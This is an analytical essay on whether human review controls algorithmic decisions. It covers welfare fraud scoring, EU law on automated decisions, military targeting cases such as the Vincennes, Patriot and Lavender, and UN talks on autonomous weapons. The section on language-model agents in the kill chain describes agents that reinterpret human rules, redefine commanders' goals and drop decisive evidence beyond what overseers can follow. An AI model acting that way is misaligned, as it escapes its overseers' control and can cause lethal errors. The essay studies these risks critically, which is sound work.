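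A design that serves one purpose can make another harder to achieve. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) consider systems that consult a human repeatedly while working out a result. For example, the fraud software might ask the caseworker whether a move was voluntary and then whether she trusts the landlord. Her answers would make the result easier to explain to the claimant, but Chiodo and colleagues argue that they would also make it harder to tell whose contribution led to a mistake. They call this trade-off unavoidable, which may be too strong. If the software is predictable enough, an investigator could rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the recommendation changes.

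### Testing the baseline argument

The baseline argument can now be set out in full.

1. Cues, other people and institutions already shape human decisions, so human control was imperfect before algorithms arrived.
2. Control as imperfect as this was worth little.
3. Algorithmic advice influences people in the same way as these older forces, and does no more harm.
4. So algorithmic advice removes little control that mattered.

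The second and third premises support the conclusion separately. If human control was worth little, the strength of the algorithm's influence doesn't matter. Nor does the value of human control matter if the algorithm merely replaces an influence that was just as bad. A defender who switches between the two premises can make the argument look stronger than it is.

The first premise is true, at least of irrelevant numbers and social pressure.

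The second premise is mistaken because imperfect control can still protect people. Suppose that before the software arrives, the caseworker is so busy that she notices the decisive letter in only 60 of every 100 honest claims under suspicion. With the red flags, she notices it in 30. Her control was already poor, but weakening it means that 30 more claimants in every 100 lose their support.

A more careful defender might say that critics compare real decision-makers who have algorithms with ideal ones who don't. Heller makes this kind of complaint about critics of autonomous weapons. The complaint is fair, and comparing the same office before and after it bought the software would address it. That comparison could favour the software. If the caseworker used to suspect anyone with a foreign name, and the flag directs her attention elsewhere, an honest claimant's letter may have a better chance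 than before.

The third premise is more plausible. A fraud score can influence a caseworker much as an irrelevant number or a senior colleague's advice does, and the effect may be small, as it was on the judge in Dane County.

But one program can push thousands of decisions in the same direction, while human influences vary from one caseworker to another. One caseworker may distrust people who move often, and another may distrust people who are paid in cash. Suppose each caseworker, working without software, wrongly stops one honest claim in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. If three of them look at the same honest claim, all three will get it wrong only one time in a thousand. Now suppose the software wrongly flags one honest claim in ten and every caseworker follows it. Each caseworker makes as many mistakes as before, but they all make the same ones. The chance that all three get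 the claim wrong rises to one in ten, and asking for a second or third opinion no longer helps the claimant.

An experiment that examines one decision at a time would miss this harm. Auditors might miss it too, because they often find mistakes by investigating why one office stops more payments than another, and here no office stands out.

Older influences can also be uniform. A national rule affects every office, and a newspaper campaign against benefit cheats can too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how performance targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued rather than for accuracy. Many employees processed the notices without properly reviewing them.

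Uniformity also has advantages. Crootof and colleagues point out that algorithms are better than people at treating like cases alike. Once somebody discovers that a program penalises people for moving house, a single correction can protect every claimant, whereas retraining a thousand caseworkers would take much longer. So the third premise fails as a general claim, but that doesn't mean algorithmic influence is always worse. The harm from a shared mistake depends on whether someone can notice it and has the power to change the program.

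### When the system does better alone

The baseline argument is strongest if its defender compares results instead of arguing that human control is worth little. If the software alone makes fewer and less serious mistakes than the software and the caseworker together, there is no safety reason to have her approve each claim. This can happen, since Douer and Meyer's students did worse with a good system than the system would have done without them.

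The person doing the checking is also in an awkward position. The EDPS cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure the machine is doing it well.

Safety could still justify having staff audit the software, but not having them approve every stop. Someone has to establish that the software does better, since the risk tool in Dane County didn't. Someone also has to keep checking, because a sudden rise in rents could make thousands of honest people move twice in a year. Staff could do this by investigating a random sample of claims each month without seeing the flags.

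Anyone who still wants the caseworker to approve each stop must appeal to another purpose and accept the resulting harm. Suppose the software alone would wrongly stop 5 honest claims in every 1,000, and requiring the caseworker's approval raises the number to 9. Four more claimants in every 1,000 would lose their housing support so that a human could make the decision. If the aim is to respect claimants, it would be reasonable to ask them whether they want this.

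An office can often achieve the same purpose with fewer resources. An official who explains a proposed stop and listens to the claimant before it takes effect could serve both dignity and consent, and would need to see only the claimants who object. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human might play in an automated process, and several have nothing to do with accuracy, such as slowing the process down or preserving someone's job. These may be legitimate aims, but an office that includes a human for these reasons should not describe that person as a safeguard against mistakes.

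### How law separates influenced decisions from automated ones

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If any human approval were enough, a company could avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every automated decision without reviewing it.

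In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen*. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to lenders, who then decide about loans. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

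Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court feared that companies could get around Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, by the British law firm TLT, explains that SCHUFA would then have had no duty to tell applicants about the logic behind the score, and the bank couldn't have told them because it didn't have that information. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition has exceptions, but TLT thinks it unclear whether any of them covers SCHUFA.

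Under the ruling, lenders' behavior matters as well as their formal power to decide. That is a better test than whether they have a "refuse" button, but how often they refuse, like an override rate, can't show whether they are deferring to the system or independently agreeing with one that is usually right. An office could find out by hiding the flag in a random share of cases, as the researchers did with the recommendations in Dane County.

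An American court put more weight on formal freedom. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a risk assessment program that judges consult at sentencing. In a passage that Crootof and colleagues quote, the court called it "merely one tool available to a court" and stressed that judges may rely on parts of an assessment and reject others. But a judge who followed every score would have the same freedom, so it doesn't prove that judges think for themselves. The court may still have been right that they do, since risk scores seem to have had at most modest effects on them.

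Poland's employment service shows how people can be formally free to overrule an algorithm but have little freedom to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, according to the EDPS, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Although advisers formally made the decisions, many were probably what the EDPS, borrowing a term from Ben Wagner, calls "quasi-automation".

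The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and supervise it accordingly. This is advice about good practice, and the EDPS says it isn't interpreting the law. It also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The caseworker's "refuse" button gives her a way to intervene, and she can find the letter in two clicks. But a ten-minute form for every refusal weakens her agency, and a chart that ranks staff by closed claims may give her the wrong intentions.

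Some evidence suggests that an employer's interests affect oversight in this way. The EDPS describes a study by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) that included experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Participants were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent such problems through design. It requires developers to build high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Davidovic notes that the Commission's original proposal treated algorithms that determine eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so the caseworker's software would probably count as high-risk if her office were in the EU.

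Chiodo and colleagues argue that words such as "effective" and "meaningful" rule out arrangements where a human can only let a process continue or halt it. They would prefer the law to require systems that use human input along the way. In their view, a human at the bank formally took the last step after SCHUFA produced a score, but that step had become only monitoring.

A caseworker who can only accept or reject a proposed stop is also merely monitoring under their classification. But an honest claimant only needs her to refuse the stop. If she has time to read the letter and can refuse without penalty, she may protect claimants better than a colleague who answers a dozen of the software's questions and never sees the letter. The number of times a system consults a human is therefore a poor measure of effective oversight.

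Article 14 doesn't yet bind the developers of such systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation in force from 27 July postponed the date, the National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. The postponement doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so a claimant in the EU who suspects that nobody read her letter can already ask whether a human really made the decision.

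## What shapes a targeting decision

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so Article 14 does not bind the maker of the targeting officer's software. The people at the medical depot also cannot ask in advance whether a human really decided to strike them. Their protection depends on the process that put the building on the officer's screen, most of which takes place before he looks at it.

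### From the drone to the approval

A targeting decision starts when someone points a sensor. Suppose an analyst sends a drone to watch a road at night because fighters have been moving supplies after dark. For three nights, the drone films lorries stopping at a depot. Patients' relatives queue at its door during the day, but no drone films them.

The next step is data fusion, which combines reports from different sources into one picture. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives the example of a radar that records a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera that records one at 38. A person or a program then has to determine whether that is one vehicle or two. Her main example of data fusion is Lattice, a battle-management platform. Its maker, Anduril, says that it connects thousands of sensors and weapons, filters out noise and ranks what is left. In the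 officer's case, similar software might link the lorries to an intercepted call about a delivery. It might also rank the charity's report low because it is a week old, so that the report drops out of the picture.

During nomination, a model matches the building to earlier weapons stores and outlines it, and an analyst forwards the match as a proposed target. A legal adviser then reviews the target folder under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol requires attackers to verify that a target is military and prohibits attacks if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the folder wrongly describes the building as a weapons store that is empty at night, her advice may be wrong even if she applies these rules correctly to the information in the folder.

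| Step | Who or what selects the information | What the approving officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The analyst who sends the drone at night | The footage, and the hours of filming if he asks |
| Data fusion | Software that ranks reports by age and by fit with other reports | The other database, if he has access and time |
| Nomination | A model, and the analyst who forwards its match | Whether the image fits the label, but rarely why the model chose this building |
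| Legal review | The people and software that filled the folder | Whether the lawyer looked at anything outside it |
| Approval | The designer of the screen, and whoever set the time limit | Whatever he can open in a few minutes |

Procedures differ between armed forces, and an urgent target may pass through several steps at once. But the order of the steps explains why adding reviewers at the end can achieve little. Suppose that 100 buildings reach the last two steps by mistake, and that the fact that would have ruled out 70 of them was lost during fusion. A lawyer and an officer who read only the folder could save at most the other 30, however careful they were. If each finds the decisive fact 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they will save about 25. More time with the folder could only raise that number towards 30.

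The lawyer's clearance may also reassure the officer too much. He might take it as a second opinion on whether the building holds weapons, when she has only assumed that it does.

### The Vincennes

When the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, people in the ship's own control room distorted the information. The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with recordings from the Aegis system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one operator had linked it to a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used.

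Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The operator had probably picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military planes shared. Once someone had called the contact an F-14, others in the room interpreted later readings to fit that label, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, the Stark, killing 37 sailors.

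The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He relied on what his crew called out. The large displays in front of him didn't show the aircraft's altitude, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later recommended adding it. Rogers could have asked someone to read the altitude again, but he had no particular reason to think the men reporting it were wrong.

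Those are the official findings, but Iran's government maintained that the Americans had attacked the airliner deliberately, and it took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. In 1992, Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, contrary to what the Pentagon first told the public. The ship's location matters for the legality of its conduct, but it doesn't explain why the crew misread the altitude.

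The captains of the two nearby warships deferred to the Vincennes because they trusted its Aegis system too much, while the Vincennes's own crew paid too little attention to what the system recorded. The case supports the baseline argument that human judgment in combat was distorted before anyone added algorithmic advice. It also suggests that a computer can improve that judgment, since a plain altitude figure in front of the captain might have contradicted what he was hearing.

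### The Patriot shootdowns

In two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the mistake began in the Patriot missile system. On 23 March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were too broad, and the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also not fully connected to the wider network, where others might have recognised the aircraft. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

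The crew may not have shown automation bias in the strict sense, because they had a track that behaved like a missile and no signal identifying a friendly aircraft. Most of the evidence that would have saved the Tornado was elsewhere, as the charity's report was in the officer's case.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it met nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had mistaken one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms. Even if it had caught all nine missiles, almost half of its alarms would have been wrong. As with the fraud flags, operators could not have learned this from the system's overall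 accuracy.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army and Navy use their Patriot and Aegis air defence systems. It traces much of the difference in how far crews rely on automation to training and doctrine. Operators therefore learn some of their trust in automation from the military, and that bears on how much blame they deserve.

### Target lists in Gaza

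The evidence about Israel's targeting systems comes mainly from anonymous officers and the army's denials, rather than from an inquiry with access to the logs. In 2023 and 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with Israeli intelligence personnel about Habsora ("the Gospel"), which recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants.

The anonymous sources cited by Amoroso and colleagues alleged that the targeting division had gone from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had given much the same figures in public, so that claim doesn't depend on the anonymous sources. One source compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mostly to check that the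 target was male. According to the reports, Lavender had an error rate of about 10 per cent, and the people it wrongly marked included some with little or no connection to a militant group.

In a reply that the *Guardian* published in April 2024, the Israeli army denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

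The army and the sources disagree about what Lavender is, but their accounts of the human check could both be accurate, because the army described what its directives require and the sources described what they did. An employer can require an independent examination but leave only 20 seconds for it, as the benefits office did with its thirty claims. To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know how long analysts spent on each name, how many they rejected, and whether they opened the underlying intelligence before approving.

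Amoroso and colleagues go further, treating the 10 per cent error rate as known and concluding that Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking impermissible targets. Their conclusion is reasonable if the sources are right, but the figure comes from unnamed people and would change with the standard for counting someone as a militant.

The press reports said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, a figure that Faris (2026) repeats in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*. At 20 seconds each, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours; at ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours. If 10 per cent of the names were mistaken, 3,700 people would be on the list in error, and checking that they were male would clear hardly any of the men among them. Faris argues that human control depends less on how sophisticated an algorithm is than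 on how many targets it offers in the time available to question them. That seems right about time, but even with more of it, a reviewer who saw only what the software had selected would be misled.

Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish time that is inherently scarce from time that superiors have made scarce. A nuclear missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and no commander can extend that. Some planners hope that AI will detect a launch sooner, giving leaders longer to decide. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so somebody must verify the detection. If the software saves three minutes and checking it takes five, leaders have two minutes less to decide. The Patriot crew's minute was inherently scarce. In Gaza, if the sources are right, commanders could have allowed more than 20 seconds, so they bear more of the responsibility for a poor check.

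### The school in Iran

During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab. The *New York Times* reported on 11 March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault. NBC News reported that Democrats had asked the Pentagon about the strike and any role AI had played in it. A website called Awesome Agents ran a headline claiming that AI had "likely" caused the bombing and that the bombing had killed 175 people. Davidovic cites all three reports in her discussion of the military use of language models, but doesn't claim that such a model selected the school.

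A role for AI remains unproven. The preliminary finding, as reported, concerns who was at fault, and the Democrats' question is not evidence that AI was involved. AI was available in this war. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy cites the campaign as an example of AI's growing use in generating targets and says the Americans attacked as many as 1,000 a day. But the scale of the campaign doesn't show how one particular building got onto the target list.

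An investigation would have to find the step where the error entered. For example, if an old database entry still described the school as a military building, it could have misled a human analyst as easily as a program. AI would matter if it had nominated the building or ranked newer evidence so low that nobody saw it.

### Experiments with friend and foe

Amoroso and colleagues describe the evidence for automation bias in time-critical military decisions as anecdotal. The largest experiment on the subject, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. In some versions, the researchers described the adviser as highly competent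 or thoroughly tested.

Harder tasks and better descriptions of the adviser affected how people responded, and so did their experience with AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to AI advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gave its officers a single afternoon's introduction to AI might therefore make them more credulous. But the experiment compared people who already differed in experience, so it can't show how a course would change any one of them.

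In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw brief images of people marked as enemies or civilians, decided which they had seen, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed themselves, which made their decisions substantially worse. When it agreed, they felt more confident, even though its agreement was random.

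In both experiments the participants were ordinary adults, and no lives were at stake. Holbrook's participants didn't know that the advice was random, and a person who has only glimpsed an image may reasonably assume that a machine identified it more accurately. Holbrook's study shows how much people trust a system before they have any evidence that it is reliable. A trained officer who had watched the same system fail for a month might behave quite differently, and Douer and Meyer's students learned to give less weight to a poor system when they received feedback.

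Unlike these participants, an officer also has a motive to follow the software. His superiors will blame him if he overrides it and the building turns out to hold weapons, but he can blame the software if he follows it and the building holds medicines. Amoroso and colleagues note that this asymmetry discourages overrides, and it would do so even in someone with no cognitive bias.

This doesn't mean officers should override algorithms more often. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The US Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn thinks that placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and would rely more on testing, doctrine and training. Engineers can test a launch, which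 has a known right outcome, thousands of times, but nobody can test in the same way whether a particular building is a depot.

### Agents that choose the evidence

In the chain described above, people had at least chosen the rules the software used to rank reports. Davidovic's 2026 argument concerns systems that leave more of these choices to a language model. The kind of agent she has in mind combines a model with tools, such as databases and drones, and a record of its past actions. The model turns an instruction into a plan, uses the tools, checks the results and repeats these steps until it classifies the goal as met.

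She admits that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with this, and says there is no public evidence that Lattice works this way. But an American defence strategy of January 2026 included plans for agents covering everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). A few days later the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prizes for technology that would let people direct unmanned vehicles in plain language.

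Davidovic names four features that make these agents useful, and argues that the same features displace human judgment.

- **Initiative.** The agent can send another drone, or decide that it needs no human input, without a new instruction. If it has recorded that tree shade once altered a vehicle's colour, it may accept a lower level of confidence the next time.
- **Interpretation.** It can combine a drone's video, a patrol's written report and an intercepted message, and treat a discrepancy between them as significant. Even where programmers have written a rule for consulting a human, the model may interpret what the rule requires.
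- **Goal-directed planning.** A commander might say "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent divides this into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears, so it partly redefines what the commander wanted.
- **Dynamic memory.** An agent may raise its estimate of a threat because a similar pattern once preceded an ambush. An observer who doesn't know about the earlier pattern can't easily tell whether the agent has noticed something or made a mistake.

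With older software, people had to set the goals and labels in advance. With an agent, a commander could say mid-operation that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, and the agent would search all the available footage for, say, a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. Davidovic doesn't dispute this advantage, but she still has an objection.

1. Human judgment in targeting is adequate only if it forms a key part of the explanation, and of the justification, for what happened.
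2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis are among the main reasons why forces strike one target and not another.
3. When agents do this work, the initiative and the interpretation pass from people to machines.
4. So where agents do this work in lethal operations, human judgment is inadequate.

Davidovic intends the first premise to be modest. It requires that human judgment be among the first things we should mention when explaining why the strike happened, but a human need not make every choice. The premise is also meant to hold whether human control is supposed to serve safety, responsibility or another of the purposes discussed earlier.

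The third premise is the weakest. Older systems that learned from data also ranked evidence in ways nobody had chosen case by case, and Davidovic accepts that they were already opaque. The difference is therefore one of degree, and armed forces could measure it by placing a report like the charity's in a database and recording how often the agent passes it on.

### Three objections and her replies

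Davidovic agrees that humans needn't decide at every step, but argues that judgment too far removed from the result no longer explains it. A critic might object that people exercise their judgment when they develop and test the agent. But an agent that keeps changing its plan based on its memory may do things that neither its developers nor its commander intended.

Her reply is weaker if people can set limits that the agent can't reinterpret. Suppose a commander forbids nominating any target within 500 metres of a registered clinic, and a separate program with fixed rules enforces this. His judgment then explains why such a building was spared, whatever the agent inferred about it. Davidovic recommends that the language model not control some elements of these systems. But such a limit would not have helped the charity's depot unless someone had registered it.

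The second objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic answers that the agent processes too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow without another automated system, which would also have to interpret the information it monitored. The human would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected instead of whether the building was a weapons store, and that requires different training. She also doubts that people could review the agent's work afterwards without automated help. This seems too pessimistic, because random audits like those suggested for the fraud software would show investigators how often the agent dropped a decisive report, although they would come too late to prevent some mistaken strikes.

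Davidovic answers the objection that a human still approves the strike by comparing the approving officer to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's case file. The police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out video evidence that he was elsewhere. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. The best explanation for the charge is the police officer's omission, even though the prosecutor made the decision and signed the papers.

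The comparison works for facts that never reach the officer, but less well for those that do. Suppose an agent nominates 40 buildings, and the officer reads the evidence and refuses ten. His judgment explains why those ten were not struck. It also helps to explain the 30 strikes, if he would have refused any of them on different evidence. How much a final approval explains therefore depends on how responsive the officer is to the evidence he sees, and on how much of the relevant information it includes.

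If a human analyst had left out the charity's report, the officer would have been just as ignorant and would have had no more control. Yet Davidovic's condition could still have been met, because the analyst's judgment would have explained the strike. Her argument is therefore about whether human judgment shapes the outcome anywhere in the chain, and it shows less about whether the person at the end has control. A defender of the baseline argument could say that the officer has only exchanged one filter for another. But a human analyst, like Okafor in the benefits office, can answer questions and be blamed for a careless omission.

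Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents in data fusion and battle management would be unrealistic. She recommends better testing, including tests of humans and agents together, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. She also warns against treating a final signature as a safeguard where it can't work, since it may distract people from measures that would work. She thinks human checks can help in other cases, for example by reducing the risks from software that recognises objects for one-way attack weapons.

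### What states have agreed to require

In 2024, many governments endorsed a legally non-binding blueprint at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series that began in The Hague in 2023. The blueprint calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. An expert commission that grew out of the summits published its own guidance in 2025. As Davidovic reports, the commission warns of an "erosion of human judgment" in decisions about force and asks people to keep both the capacity to judge right and wrong and the responsibility for what they do. Its guidance covers the whole life of an AI system, so it applies to decision support as well as autonomous weapons.

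The United Nations talks are narrower. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons and adopts texts only by consensus. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. It lists ways of achieving this:

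- a human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- those responsible can anticipate the weapon's effects, if necessary by limiting its targets, area, duration and number of attacks;
- the system can't significantly change its mission without human intervention, even by learning as it goes;
- people can deactivate it in time, or it can disable itself.

Under the draft, states should also reduce automation bias "as much as possible", provide understandable screens, and train operators in what the weapon can and can't do. The third measure on the list would rule out some of what Davidovic describes, because an agent that rewrites its goals based on its memory could be changing its own mission.

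The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. The group's chair presented it to a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and said that it requires control and human judgment and specifies how people should exercise them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes that requirement but reports that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, design and development, or the weapons' predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep the last four. Commanders can hardly limit effects that nobody can predict, and the committee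 regards predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful control.

States also read the surviving words differently. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the report's adoption that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and don't require constant direct control. Austria, by contrast, said the outcome fell well below its expectations and wanted it to become the basis for a treaty. We can therefore infer little from consensus on the phrase about how much an officer must understand or how long he must have to decide.

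In any case, the text does not cover the officer's own decision. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the final definition, which covers combinations of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that only recommends a strike can't engage a target. But the definition depends on what a system can do, and the lawyer Aurel Sari argues there that it could include loosely networked sensors and analytical programs. If the officer's software could also launch a missile by itself, the combination might fall under the definition even when he approved every strike.

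Several experts told Gulf News that, for this reason, the talks miss much of the problem. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations pointed out that targeting and decision-support systems are already in wide use, and asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgment.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. Until states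 agree on more, how long the officer must spend with a target folder, and whether he can access the database that holds the charity's report, depends on his own country's rules and existing humanitarian law.

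## Whether everyday and military decisions differ in kind

The continuity argument is based on a resemblance between everyday and military decisions. A driver follows her phone's directions around a traffic jam, a patient takes the tablets her doctor recommends, and a caseworker drops a suspicion because a colleague talks her out of it. All three rely on advice they couldn't have worked out for themselves, but hardly anyone would say they had lost control of what they were doing. An officer who accepts a target from his software seems to be in much the same position.

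1. People who follow route planners, doctors and colleagues remain in control of what they do and responsible for it.
2. Targeting officers follow their software in the same way.
3. So targeting officers also remain in control and responsible.

The baseline argument and the continuity argument start from similar examples, but it would be hard to defend both at once. In the baseline argument, human control was too poor for algorithms to do it much harm, while in the continuity argument, human control was good enough and still is.

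### An argument that runs both ways

Filler defends a version of continuity. He points out that the telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile each left commanders less time and made them rely on authority delegated in advance. In his view, AI intensifies this old problem without creating a new moral category, and trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) adds support by arguing that military command has never had a single moral decision-maker, and that armed forces have had centuries to develop ways of assigning responsibility along the chain of command, though AI will require them to develop these further.

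Filler's comparison doesn't show that the officer at the screen was in control, even if somebody is responsible for the decision. We blame someone who fires on an unverified report because he could have verified it. When an operator has no time to react, Filler himself places responsibility with the people who wrote the rules and authorised the system.

Critics use the same everyday examples to reach the opposite conclusion. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl argues that systems such as Google Maps, Netflix's "top picks" and smartwatches that suggest rest often steer people without their noticing, and that military software does too. She thinks the law of war wrongly assumes a perfectly rational decision-maker who controls his tools. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, also rejects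 the idea that technology is a neutral tool. She cites digital assistants that take over part of their users' memory and navigation, and argues that the operator of an AI weapon is less its controller than one element in a larger system.

One could also reverse the argument. Someone who is certain that an officer with four seconds to decide has no control could accept that the cases are alike and conclude that drivers and patients have none either. Both versions are valid, so the likeness between the cases is no reason to prefer one over the other.

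If the driver's phone directs her onto a bridge that a flood has closed, she sees the barrier and stops. She keeps control because she can check the directions against the road. On an unlit road in thick fog, with the barrier washed away, she might follow the same directions into the river, and most people would excuse her. The first premise is therefore true of ordinary driving because drivers have ways to notice bad advice. Whether the officer is like her depends on how many such ways he has.

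### What war might change

Ogigau (2026) lists the conditions that the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called the fog of war: incomplete information, time pressure, deception by an enemy and a threat to life. Military decisions may also be irreversible. Officers work under orders and may never learn whether they were right, and their victims can't object beforehand. Any of these conditions could make advice more influential or reduce officers' capacity to respond to reasons, but some may only increase the care officers owe to the people they could harm.

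High stakes mainly increase the care he owes. Suppose that acting wrongly is *k* times as bad as wrongly holding back, and that *p* is the probability that the recommendation to act is right. Acting is the better choice only if

p > k / (k + 1)

If stopping an honest claim is 4 times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, a caseworker should be more than 80 per cent sure that a claim is fraudulent before stopping it. If bombing a medical depot is 99 times as bad as sparing a weapons store, an officer should be more than 99 per cent sure that a building is a weapons store before bombing it. The caseworker could therefore reasonably rely on a system that is right nine times in ten, but it would be reckless for the officer to do so, even if both were equally able to think for themselves. The fear of killing someone might also make an officer check the system's advice more carefully, or depend on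 it more. Experiments in which no one's life is at risk are a poor guide to which is more likely.

A decision also calls for more care when it can't be undone, as with a military strike, because later review can't repair a mistake and any checking has to happen beforehand. Everyday decisions can be irreversible too. An office can repay a claimant, but the money won't give her back a home she has already lost.

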